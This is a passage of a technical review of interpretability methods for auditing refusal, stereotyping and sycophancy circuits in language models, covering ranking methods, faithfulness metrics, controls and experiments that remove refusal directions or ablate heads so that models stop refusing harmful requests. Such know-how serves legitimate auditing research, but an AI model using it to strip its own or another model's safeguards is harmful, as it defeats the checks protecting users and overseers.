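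Direct contributions can also be hard to interpret when they cancel. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied refusal in a mixture-of-experts model, where each MLP block contains many small networks and only some run on a given token. Near the output, the block in layer 17 contributed −3.0 to the refusal logit and the one in layer 18 contributed +2.5. The researchers instead based their conclusion on gradient times activation, which gave +9.5 for the layer 18 block, −8.9 for the attention in the same layer and almost nothing elsewhere. An auditor who ranked whole layers by net contribution could have missed layer 18, because its two large parts nearly cancel.

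### Sparse autoencoder features as the unit

Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break an activation into features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder computes how strongly each feature is present, with most at zero, and rebuilds the activation from the rest. Researchers label each feature from the text that activates it most, and the auditor can patch or rank features like any other unit.

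The rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly:

activation = sum of active features + reconstruction error

If the auditor leaves out the error, the intervention runs on an altered model that lacks whatever the dictionary failed to capture. If the auditor keeps it, the circuit can include a unit with no interpretation. Arora and colleagues included the error in a circuit whenever its score was high enough. They also cite work showing that one concept can split across several features.

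Features were supposed to make up for this by giving smaller circuits, since earlier comparisons had found that neuron circuits needed far more units. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and found that those comparisons had wrongly used the MLP block's output, where the neurons have already been mixed together. Using the neurons' values before mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

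The rest of the gap closed when the researchers replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier during the backward pass. Keeping about 200 neurons then preserved almost the whole score. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether units correspond to a concept, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. They swapped the chosen units between prompts and counted how often the model's output changed as predicted. On easy science questions, swaps that targeted the answer in Gemma 2 2B succeeded 82% of the time with ordinary dimensions of the activation and 70% with autoencoder features, averaged over layers. These tasks are very different from refusal or stereotyping, where labelled features might still be useful despite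 the error they introduce. But the results give no reason to expect that using them would produce smaller or more accurate circuits.

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues (MIB) compares rankings by the circuits they produce. The evaluators build circuits of several sizes from each ranking, starting at 0.1% of the edges, and measure the faithfulness of each. They summarise the results with two scores. CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across those sizes, so 0 is best. CPR is the average faithfulness, which can exceed 1 because a circuit without the components that work against an answer may favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. CMD suits an audit better because finding components that work against refusal also improves a ranking's CMD score.

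The table gives CMD for selected models and tasks. The RelP figures come from Arora and colleagues, and the hybrid ensemble figures come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Ranking method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
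| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| RelP | – | – | – | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |

In the 2025 results, EAP-IG on inputs was the best method on average. Its advantage is clearer on CPR, where it scored 2.08 on the name task in Llama 3.1 8B and EAP scored 0.85. On CMD, EAP did slightly better on both Llama tasks in the table. RelP's average CMD over five Llama tasks was 0.08, the same as EAP's, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark.

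The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges it can remove. The paper behind it, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), reports the best overall result on the leaderboard. On CPR, the ensemble scored 2.43 for GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs. But the shared task lists results for the ensemble on only three combinations of model and task, none with a model above half a billion parameters.

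The poor result for exact patching on Qwen matters more for the choice of method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it was so slow. They also point out that it measures the effect of each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. If either of two heads is enough to make a model refuse, patching them one at a time shows almost no effect for either. A closer approximation to exact patching, such as the second-order correction, would miss them too.

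None of the benchmark's tasks involves refusal or social bias, so it can't show which method ranks best for those behaviours.

### Choosing a method

The number of units matters more than the size of the model when choosing between exact patching and gradient estimates. Exact patching of every head and MLP block is practical even for models with several billion parameters, so an auditor who works with these units often doesn't need gradient estimates.

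| Question | Unit and model size | Ranking method |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts affect the score? | Heads and MLP blocks, up to several billion parameters | Exact activation patching of all of them |
| Which connections affect it? | Edges, tested up to 8 billion parameters | EAP-IG on inputs with five steps, compared with plain EAP |
| Which neurons affect it? | Neurons, up to about 8 billion parameters | RelP |
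| Which neurons affect it? | Neurons, 9 to 32 billion parameters | Attribution patching corrected by a few hundred exact measurements per layer |
| Which parts write the refusal? | Heads and MLP blocks, any size | Direct logit attribution |
| Which earlier part starts it? | Heads, any size | Activation interchange in both directions |
| Which concepts are involved? | Autoencoder features, where someone has trained them for the model | Attribution patching or RelP, with the reconstruction error as a separate unit |

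An auditor looking for triggers shouldn't use direct logit attribution to choose which heads to interchange, because it would exclude the heads the auditor is trying to find. With any gradient ranking, it is worth running exact patching on the candidates near the cut-off as well as those at the top, since a badly underestimated component is more likely to fall just below the cut-off.

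## Testing whether the ranked components cause the behaviour

A ranking only gives the auditor candidates. To test them, the auditor puts the candidate circuit and the rest of the network in different states and measures the score. In a circuit-only run, the circuit C keeps its clean activations while everything outside it takes corrupted ones. In a circuit-ablated run, C takes corrupted activations and the rest stays clean. Writing m for the score, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu define faithfulness (F) and necessity (N) as

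F(C) = [m(C only) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

N(C) = [m(clean) − m(C ablated)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Suppose the refusal log-odds are 5 on the clean prompt and −5 on the corrupted one. If the circuit-only run gives 4, F is 9/10, or 90%. If the circuit-ablated run gives −2, N is 7/10, or 70%. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if F is at least 85%, a convention they take from Hanna and colleagues.

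### Why an audit needs both F and N

Ablating C is the same as keeping only the rest of the network, so N(C) equals 1 minus the faithfulness of the rest. A low N(C) therefore means that the rest of the network can produce most of the behaviour without C.

This happens when the model has a backup component. Suppose the score is max(a, b), the larger of two components' activations, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the auditor keeps only a, the score is max(1, 0) = 1, so F is 100%. If the auditor ablates only a, the score is max(0, 1) = 1, so N is 0. Both results are correct, but either could mislead on its own. If a and b both make the model favour "she" after "nurse", an auditor who measured only F could conclude that a is the source of the stereotype, but disabling a would leave the stereotype unchanged. An auditor who measured only N could conclude that neither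 component matters.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate and describes two others. An AND gate requires both components to produce the score, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions.

| Score | F of a alone | N of a alone | F and N of a and b together |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b), an OR gate | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| min(a, b), an AND gate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
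| a + b, an ADDER gate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Whether components form an AND gate or an OR gate also affects the ranking. The two heads that exact patching misses form an OR gate, because either is enough to make the model refuse. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run finds both components of an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run does the opposite. Heimersheim and Nanda give redundant backup attention heads as an example of an OR gate in real transformers. An auditor who only patches corrupted activations into a clean run may therefore leave the backups off the list of candidates.

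Even a circuit with F and N of 100% can be incomplete. Suppose three components contribute 4, 2 and −2 to the score on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one, so the full score is 4. The first component alone has an F of 4/4 and an N of 4/4, because the other two cancel. To test for such omissions, Hanna and colleagues describe ablating random components in both the model and the circuit and checking that they still behave alike. In the example, ablating the second component would lower the model's score to 2 but leave the circuit's at 4. They caution that the test is demanding to run and that it is unclear how to choose the ablations.

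The auditor should also report the circuit's size, since the whole network always has an F and N of 100%.

### Controls

High values of F and N can still support a false conclusion about what the circuit does. Each of the following controls excludes one.

| Control | False conclusion it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random sets of the same size | These components matter, when any set of that size would have the same effect |
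| Random sets with the same number of components in each layer | The ranking found the right components, when it found only the right layers |
| Held-out prompts | The circuit carries the behaviour in general, when it only fits the prompts used to find it |
| Harmless prompts | The components control refusal of harmful requests, when they control refusal of everything |
| Tests of general ability | The components are specific to the behaviour, when removing them damages the whole model |
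| Full generated answers | The model behaves differently, when only its next-token score has changed |

The random control needs many draws, because a circuit no better than random would still beat all of three draws one time in four. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. Random edge sets are easy to beat, though, because their edges seldom form a connected path through the network. A connected random graph, which Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used in their sycophancy experiments, is a harder test.

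Damaging random parts of a model can greatly change how often it refuses. *SafeEvo* (2026) zeroed between 7,677 and 10,376 entries in the MLP blocks of three models, then zeroed the same number of randomly chosen entries in each weight matrix. The table shows how often each model explicitly refused harmful requests.

| Model | Unmodified | Circuit zeroed | Matched random set zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
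| Llama 3 8B | 55.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% |

In Qwen, the random set alone produced nearly two thirds of the 60-percentage-point fall. Without this control, a reader would have credited the whole fall to the circuit. The experiment used only one random draw per model, so the size of the random effect is uncertain, but the circuit had a much larger effect in all three models.

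Smaller interventions do less incidental damage. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), ablating 50 highly ranked neurons in Qwen3 4B cut the gap in logits between refusing and complying by 64%, whereas ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. The researchers also counted how many prompts switched from refusal to compliance in the generated text, because the gap can shrink without changing any answer.

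A circuit can also preserve less of the behaviour in full answers than it does on the first-token score. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested one edge-level refusal circuit that had an F of 71.1% on the first-token score but preserved only 30.2% of the difference in refusal rates.

### Seven rankings of neuron rows

Eswar and colleagues tested each ranking by removing the neuron rows it identified. Every attention or MLP projection multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and each row of the matrix produces one number in the output. Setting the row and its bias to zero makes that number zero. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,376,256 such rows. The researchers did no retraining afterwards, so tests that removed the same number of rows differed only in which rows were removed.

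They compared seven ways of ranking the rows:

- Random assigns arbitrary scores.
- Magnitude uses the average size of the row's weights.
- Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input.
- MeanActivation uses the average size of the row's output.
- LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, passes a share of the model's output back through each layer to the rows that contributed to it.
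- IG is integrated gradients, with 16 steps from a baseline of zero.
- Consensus-2 averages a row's ranks under LRP and IG.

The first level of the test used ordinary text. For each ranking, the researchers zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows and, separately, the highest-ranked 30%, measuring perplexity each time. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a value of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If a ranking is valid, perplexity should be low when the lowest-ranked rows are zeroed and high when the highest-ranked rows are. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, which normally has a perplexity of 10.6. Repeatability is the rank correlation between scores computed from 8 text samples and from 128.

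| Ranking | Repeatability | Perplexity without lowest 30% | Perplexity without highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Magnitude | – | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| MeanActivation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus-2 | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |

Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity above that is worse than guessing uniformly. By this standard, removing either the highest or the lowest rows under any of the first four rankings broke the model. Eswar and colleagues summarise each ranking by the difference between the two perplexities, but this gives MeanActivation a gap of 790,875 even though both of its figures represent a broken model. The perplexity without the lowest rows is more informative. Even so, removing the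 lowest rows under Consensus-2 reduced average accuracy on eight tasks from 67.1% to 39.2%, so those rows are "dispensable" only in a relative sense.

The researchers also zeroed random rows, drawing the same number from each layer as in LRP's lowest 30%. This gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 for LRP's choice. Random rows also did better in Qwen3 8B, at 649 compared with 724. On this part of the test, LRP identified expendable layers but not expendable rows within them. IG did identify expendable rows, since zeroing its choice in Llama gave a perplexity of 98, compared with 1,301 for layer-matched random rows.

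### Installing refusal by zeroing rows

The second level tested whether a ranking could find rows connected with refusal. Using 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that pushed the model towards complying with the harmful ones:

row score = rank for promoting compliance on harmful prompts − the same rank on harmless prompts − λ · rank for importance to ordinary text

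The last term protects rows that the model needs for language in general, and λ controls how strongly it does so. Zeroing the rows with the highest scores should make the model refuse more often. A classifier then judged full answers to 500 other harmful prompts and 500 matched harmless ones in each of five domains.

The refusal rates of 82% to 95% mentioned earlier, for hate and crime prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, came from zeroing the rows chosen by LRP, IG or Consensus-2. The unmodified model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts. The higher rates are the best results from 36 combinations of λ and the number of rows, and the researchers chose the best combination using the same collection of prompts. This probably makes the rates look a little too high, although neighbouring combinations gave rates within about 10 to 20 percentage points of the best.

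For LRP, the researchers also zeroed three random sets of rows with the same number in each layer. The table shows the share of harmful prompts refused.

| Domain | Rows zeroed | LRP's rows | Random rows, average | Random rows, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 38.6% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 36.0% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
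| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Which rows are zeroed clearly matters, but the differences from the random control overstate how much zeroing the LRP rows increased refusal. On hate prompts, the refusal rate was 54 percentage points higher with the LRP rows zeroed than with random rows zeroed. But zeroing random rows lowered refusal by 21 points from the unmodified model's rate, so zeroing the LRP rows raised it by only about 33 points.

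The control also differs from LRP's selection in that the row score spares rows that matter for ordinary text, while a random draw does not. In a separate comparison, zeroing a random 2% of rows raised perplexity to 32 and left the model unable to solve any problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Zeroing the 2% that LRP selected for hate gave a perplexity of 13. Some of the control models may therefore have failed to refuse because they could no longer write a sensible answer. The researchers scored the layer-matched controls only on refusal of harmful prompts, so their results can't show whether this happened. A stricter control would draw random rows that matter about as much for ordinary text as LRP's rows do.

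The model also refused more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, with the refusal rate rising from 30% to between 57% and 88%. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain most of this increase, because changing random rows raised the rate only to between 35% and 46%.

The unmodified model solved 51% of the GSM8K problems. The edits for hate and crime lowered this by 22 to 34 percentage points, although perplexity rose by only 2 to 4. Zeroing random rows lowered it by 43 to 51 points, which suggests that the loss comes largely from zeroing any rows, rather than from a special link between refusal and arithmetic. The medical and legal edits that zeroed 10% of the rows reduced the score to 0. An auditor who tested general ability by perplexity alone would have missed most of the damage from the hate and crime edits. An audit of bias needs similar tests, because removing edges linked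 to a stereotype may also harm unrelated abilities.

### A repeatable ranking can be wrong

A ranking that comes out the same on different samples of text can still be wrong about which components the model needs, though researchers often treat such a ranking as reliable. Wanda's ranking on 8 samples was almost identical to its ranking on 128, yet removing its lowest-ranked rows wrecked the model. LRP's ranking was the least repeatable of the five checked this way, but removing its lowest-ranked rows did far less damage.

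A row with large weights or a large average output tends to have them on any text, so a ranking by size will repeat well whether or not size is related to importance. Repeatability shows that the auditor is measuring something consistently, but only an intervention can show whether the top-ranked rows cause the behaviour.

MeanActivation, the second most repeatable ranking, also failed at the second level. Zeroing the rows it selected lowered refusal of hate prompts from 48.8% to 12.4%, the opposite of the intended effect. In their introduction, Eswar and colleagues attribute the failures at both levels to "the most rank-stable selector", but the most stable was Wanda, which they didn't test on refusal. The conclusion that a repeatable ranking isn't necessarily valid holds for either ranking.

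The best method also depended on the model. IG beat LRP in 9 of 10 comparisons on two smaller Llama models, but each method won about half the domains on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. An auditor therefore can't validate a ranking method on one model and assume it works on another.

### Different rows can produce the same refusal

The rows selected by LRP and those selected by IG both installed refusal, but the two sets were mostly different. The Jaccard index between their top 1% of rows was between 0.03 and 0.06 in all four models, so each list contained only about 6% to 11% of the other. That is still well above the index of about 0.005 between LRP's list and a random one. Because each list worked with so few of the other's rows, neither is likely to be the only set of rows that can produce refusal.

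Eswar and colleagues call a ranking faithful if zeroing its top rows produces the intended effect and zeroing random rows in the same layers does not. By this they mean that the rows are sufficient and specific, and they do not claim that the rows are necessary. This differs from F, which measures whether a circuit can carry a behaviour when the rest of the network is corrupted. They instead removed the selected rows, and the rest of the network produced the refusals.

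They conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", in which many different sets of rows can each produce it. The result is also compatible with an AND gate for compliance. If answering a harmful request requires two sets of rows at once, removing either will lead to a refusal, even though neither set is a backup for the other. The two sets may also feed the same later components, which would give many places to intervene on a single mechanism. Zeroing the rows that promote compliance can't distinguish between these possibilities.

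### Does ablation create states the model never enters?

All these tests assume that a model with altered activations still works in roughly its usual way. But zeroing a row can push later layers into states that no real prompt produces, so the change in behaviour may reflect those states rather than the row's normal role. Hanna and colleagues give this as a reason to replace activations with those from a corrupted prompt instead of zeroing them.

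Replacement doesn't remove the problem entirely. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, about 1.41 from the centre. Such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but harmful if it produces the expected answer by activating a pathway the model never normally uses.

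Eswar and colleagues offer four replies to the objection:

- They compare the removal of equal numbers of high- and low-ranked rows, so any general shock from zeroing should cancel out.
- Removing random rows doesn't produce the gap between high and low that a good ranking does.
- Layer-matched random rows don't install refusal.
- After the successful edits, the model still answers matched harmless prompts and keeps much of its general ability.

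These replies answer the objection that any ablation would have made the model refuse. They are weaker against the possibility that zeroing these particular rows creates an unusual state that happens to trigger refusal. The disturbance from zeroing cancels out only if it is the same size in both comparisons, and zeroing a row with a large output disturbs the network more than zeroing one with almost no output. Zeroing random rows can't reproduce a state that depends on zeroing the selected ones. The fourth reply is also hard to reconcile with the model losing about half its ability on GSM8K.

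Grant and colleagues stress that how much unnatural states matter depends on the claim. The edited model does refuse more often, and that observation holds even if the edit produces unnatural states. But its replies do not establish that these rows help determine whether the unmodified model refuses.

Recent evidence suggests that hidden pathways are a risk for some interventions but not for all. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four models that were inactive on every test prompt. They then changed activations to make a model switch its answer, for example from "he" to "she" after a sentence about a king. In models where the planted pathways showed up as unusual activity in single neurons, 81% to 100% of a trained intervention's successes on the gender task came mainly through those pathways. These successes couldn't be identified by measuring the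 distance between the altered activation and natural ones.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their usual range. The share was about 30% in unmodified Qwen2.5 7B on a subject–verb agreement task, but only for a trained intervention that Liu and Chen had prevented from using the model's normal signal.

Their method for detecting wrong pathways could be adapted to refusal. After zeroing the rows, the auditor would keep each later neuron within the range it takes when the unmodified model refuses. If the refusals then disappeared, the edit probably relied on activity that ordinary refusals don't involve. If they remained, that would be weaker evidence that the edit relied on ordinary refusal activity, because the method was unreliable in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range but the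 combination was unnatural.

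## Tracing refusal from request to answer

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that adding or removing one direction in a chat model's activations changes whether the model refuses. Researchers find this refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. The refusal signal is a single number that gives an activation's position along this direction. This leaves open which parts of the model build the signal from the words of a request, and which parts turn it into "Sorry, I cannot".

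### Rebuilding a signal that the researchers removed

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu split Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 15 and searched separately for the edges that build the refusal signal before that layer and those that use it afterwards. On 64 held-out harmful prompts, removing the refusal direction at layer 15 alone lowered the mean refusal log-odds from 4.943 to −4.064, corresponding to a refusal probability of about 1.7%. Removing it at every layer lowered them further, to −12.642, probably because later layers otherwise write some of the signal back.

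In the search before layer 15, the corrupted run was the harmful prompt with the direction removed at every layer. The score was the refusal signal at layer 15, summed over the prompt's tokens. This search produced the connected graph mentioned earlier, with 699 of 260,956 edges and an F of 98.84%. Its N was 93.90%, so the rest of the network supplied only about 6% of the signal when these edges were corrupted.

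This doesn't show how the model normally forms the signal, because both runs contain the same harmful request. Suppose head A detects the word "bomb" and writes this to the residual stream in some other direction, and head B reads it and adds to the refusal signal. Removing the refusal direction erases B's contribution but doesn't change A's output. Patching the edge from A to B then replaces a value with an identical one, so the edge scores zero even though the signal depends on it. The 699 edges are a way to restore the signal after the researchers removed it. Finding how it normally forms would require a search that compares harmful requests with harmless ones, which the researchers did not run for refusal.

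The researchers tested whether the edges affect refusal through this one number, the refusal signal at layer 15, or through something else. They ablated the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, which need not connect, and the log-odds fell from 4.943 to −9.734. Ablating three random graphs of matched size left the log-odds between 4.55 and 4.70. With the 3,000 edges still ablated, the researchers then restored only the refusal signal at layer 15. The log-odds rose to 4.099, recovering 94.2% of the loss (95% interval 90.7% to 97.6%).

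So the damage from the ablation lay almost entirely along the refusal direction. This partly follows from the design, since the corrupted values came from a run in which the researchers' only direct change was to remove that direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu don't conclude that everything about refusal lies along one direction.

### Turning the signal into words

For the layers after 15, the researchers looked for edges that carry the effect of steering. They shifted the signal away from refusal while the model read the prompt and wrote its answer, and compared this with an ordinary run. They gave both versions of the model the same partial answer, because the versions' own answers soon contain different words and comparing those token by token would make little sense. At each position, they compared the logits of the next tokens the two versions preferred. This score covers the whole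 answer, unlike refusal log-odds.

A connected graph of 8,000 edges, 4.12% of the candidate edges, had an F of 87.05% and an N of 99.69%. The table shows how often the model refused when it wrote full responses to 64 harmful prompts.

| Condition | Refusals |
|---|---|
| No steering | 98.44% |
| Full steering | 3.13% |
| Steering only through the 8,000 edges | 9.38% |
| Steering only through a random graph | 98.44% |
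| Steering with the 8,000 edges blocked | 98.44% |
| Steering with a random graph blocked | 7.81% |

The evidence that these edges carry the steering is very clear. But the researchers found the circuit using only prompts on which steering had turned a refusal into an answer (64 out of 96). When the model refuses without steering, the signal may reach the output partly through other edges.

### One circuit or two joined together

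Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also built a two-stage circuit by joining the 699-edge graph to a separate graph of up to 10,000 edges after layer 15. They compared it with a direct circuit of the same size, made by ranking edges across the whole network at once. For both circuits, they removed the refusal direction at every layer in the corrupted run and took the score from the end of the prompt.

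| Total edges | F, two-stage | F, direct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.49% | 54.85% |
| 8,199 | 84.45% | 73.63% |
| 8,699 | 84.87% | 74.39% |
| 10,699 | 85.61% | 71.10% |

The two-stage circuit passed the researchers' 85% threshold only at its largest size. The direct circuit became less faithful when it grew from 8,699 to 10,699 edges, which can happen if some of the added edges work against refusal.

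At 10,699 edges, the two circuits differed by about 15 percentage points in F, but by about 39 points in how often the model refused when it wrote full answers. It refused 90.63% of 64 harmful prompts with only the two-stage circuit intact, compared with 51.56% with only the direct circuit intact.

Converting F back to log-odds explains most of this. The clean mean is 4.943 and the corrupted mean is −12.642, a range of about 17.6. An F of 85.61% therefore corresponds to mean log-odds near 2.4, or a refusal probability of about 92%, and an F of 71.10% corresponds to log-odds near −0.1, or about 47%. Both probabilities are close to the refusal rates in the full answers. The direct circuit recovered most of the range, but a refusal was still only about as likely as not. A threshold of 85% has no special meaning for behaviour, and an auditor who reports F should also report the circuit's mean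 log-odds.

A direct search can also find a good refusal circuit, but a larger one. The first connected direct graph with comparable faithfulness had 21,605 edges, an F of 86.50% and an N of 99.13%. With only this graph intact, the model refused 12 of 16 prompts (75%).

The two-stage circuit may have fewer edges than a direct graph partly because of how edges are counted. Its first stage passes on the whole activation at layer 15, so a single edge from that activation to a later component carries the contributions of all earlier components, whereas a direct graph needs a separate edge from each of them. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn against comparing edge counts between graphs with different boundaries.

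### Different refusal rates after the same removal

With the refusal direction removed at every layer, the model still refused 6.3% of prompts in one test of full answers, 31.25% in another, and none of 16 in a third. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

Chance is an unlikely explanation if the true refusal rate was 31.25%, because a test of 16 prompts would then produce no refusals only about once in 400 tries. If the true rate was 6.3%, this would happen about a third of the time. The normal refusal rates also differed between the tests (93.8%, 98.44% and 100%), so the prompts or settings may not have been the same. The results could also depend on the length of the answers and on whether the removal continued while the model was writing.

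The 31.25% also looks anomalous because it means that corrupting the whole network reduced refusal less than corrupting part of it. In the same test, ablating the two-stage circuit left refusal at 3.13%, and ablating the direct circuit left it at 6.25%. Some edges outside the circuits might work against refusal and become stronger when they keep their clean values, but a difference in how the researchers applied the ablation would also produce this result.

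How much refusal a circuit appears to preserve depends on which corrupted refusal rate is used as the baseline. The direct circuit's refusal rate of 51.56% preserves 30% of the difference between the normal and corrupted rates with a baseline of 31.25%, but would preserve 49% with a baseline of 6.3%. The same change would raise the two-stage circuit's percentage only from 88% to 92%. The two-stage circuit preserves more refusal with either baseline, but the raw refusal rates are a safer basis for comparison than the percentages preserved.

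### Sycophancy as a contrasting case

For sycophancy, no compact circuit that builds the signal passed the 85% threshold. The first connected graph to pass had 16,451 edges, over 20 times as many as for refusal. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also tried a second sycophancy direction, measured at layer 20 from the model's answers instead of its prompts. The largest connected graph they tested for this direction had 14,656 edges and an F of 77.1%.

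They then ran a kind of search that they had not run for refusal, comparing an instruction to be sycophantic with the opposite instruction and letting the whole activation change. A graph of 200,000 edges recovered only 82.89% of the difference in the signal. In another search, from the instruction to the output, a graph of 9,776 edges had an N of 101.1% but an F of 16.9%. The model needed those edges to favour the sycophantic answer, but the edges alone could produce little of that preference.

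Steering, however, needed few edges. A graph of 2,998 edges after layer 20 had an F of 91.63%. On a scale from 0 to 100, full steering lowered the answers' average sycophancy from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through those edges alone lowered it to 39.4. Steering results alone would have suggested that sycophancy has a compact circuit, as refusal does.

The difference between 699 edges for refusal and 16,451 for sycophancy may be partly due to the different corruptions used. The researchers removed the direction at every layer for refusal, but for sycophancy they replaced the signal with its value from the run with the opposite instruction. Refusal might also need a very large graph if the search compared harmful requests with harmless ones.

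### A small trigger that later heads depend on

Frank searched Qwen3-8B for a single attention head that starts the refusal, using 120 pairs of political questions, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall. The search identified head 17 in layer 17, which ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct logit attribution. An auditor who kept only the top hundred would have discarded it.

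Frank found the head by narrowing the candidates in stages and then running activation interchange on the ten that remained. For each pair of questions, the model first wrote the beginning of an answer to the ordinary question. Frank then measured how much less likely that beginning became after the sensitive question. Moving the head's activation from the ordinary run into the sensitive run closed 1.13% of this gap, and moving it from the sensitive run into the ordinary run opened 0.34% of it. When Frank randomly flipped the signs of the effects 10,000 times, the combined result was never as large, so the effect is very unlikely to be chance. But the effect is small, and the head is only known to be the strongest of the ten tested, because Frank did not run interchange on the other 1,142.

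This may not be a refusal trigger, for two reasons. First, an answer about the Berlin Wall is a poor answer to a question about Tiananmen Square whether or not the model refuses, so part of the gap reflects the change of topic. Second, the model seldom refused. An automated count found refusals on 9 of the 120 sensitive questions, 8 of them about Tiananmen Square. Two people who read plain-text answers from a separate run were less strict and marked 22 and 44 as refusals, both still a minority.

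To test whether later heads depend on the candidate head, Frank zeroed it and measured how much six later heads contributed directly to the refusal logits. Five contributions fell and one rose. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, zeroing the candidate weakened the later heads by 10.51% on average, compared with 3.91% for ten random heads at similar depths and 7.66% for the most disruptive of those ten. The later heads therefore depend more on the candidate than on the random heads, but zeroing a random head produces over a third of the same effect on average. MLP blocks also contributed about 23% of the direct effect on the refusal logits, and Frank hasn't yet broken that contribution down.

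Frank repeated all the stages in two other models.

| Model | Candidate trigger | Gap closed | Gap opened | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The evidence is weaker for nine further models, which have between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Frank chose a head in each by adding its two interchange effects together, so a head could qualify even if one effect was negative. The chosen heads closed between 1.0% and 4.7% of the gap, and nobody tested whether later heads depend on them. In Llama 3.3 70B, two ways of selecting candidates led to different heads, one in layer 77 and the other in layer 26. In a conference abstract of the same work, Frank described the same mechanism in all twelve models and called the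 trigger "causally necessary". The full paper is more cautious, describing the heads in the nine models as candidates and the trigger as one part of a distributed process.

Frank also found that encoding the requests greatly weakened the trigger's measured effect in all three of the closely studied models.

### Internal effects and written refusals

If a head starts the refusal, the model might stop refusing without it. Frank tested this in Phi-4-mini on harmful requests. Two people who didn't know which heads had been altered labelled 198 answers as refusals or not, and agreed on 194.

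| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| Candidate trigger only | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

The result for the trigger could reflect no effect or a fall of up to 15 percentage points. The result for the ten heads is far too large to be chance. On the 15 prompts also given to the unaltered model, 11 answers changed from refusal to something else and none changed the other way. The full answers therefore support the view that a group of heads spread over several layers contributes to refusal, but they provide little evidence about the trigger alone.

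It also isn't clear how much of the fall in refusal is specific to those ten heads. None of the six conditions altered ten randomly chosen heads for comparison, and the experiments with zeroed MLP entries showed that random damage can lower refusal considerably. A garbled answer would also count as a non-refusal.

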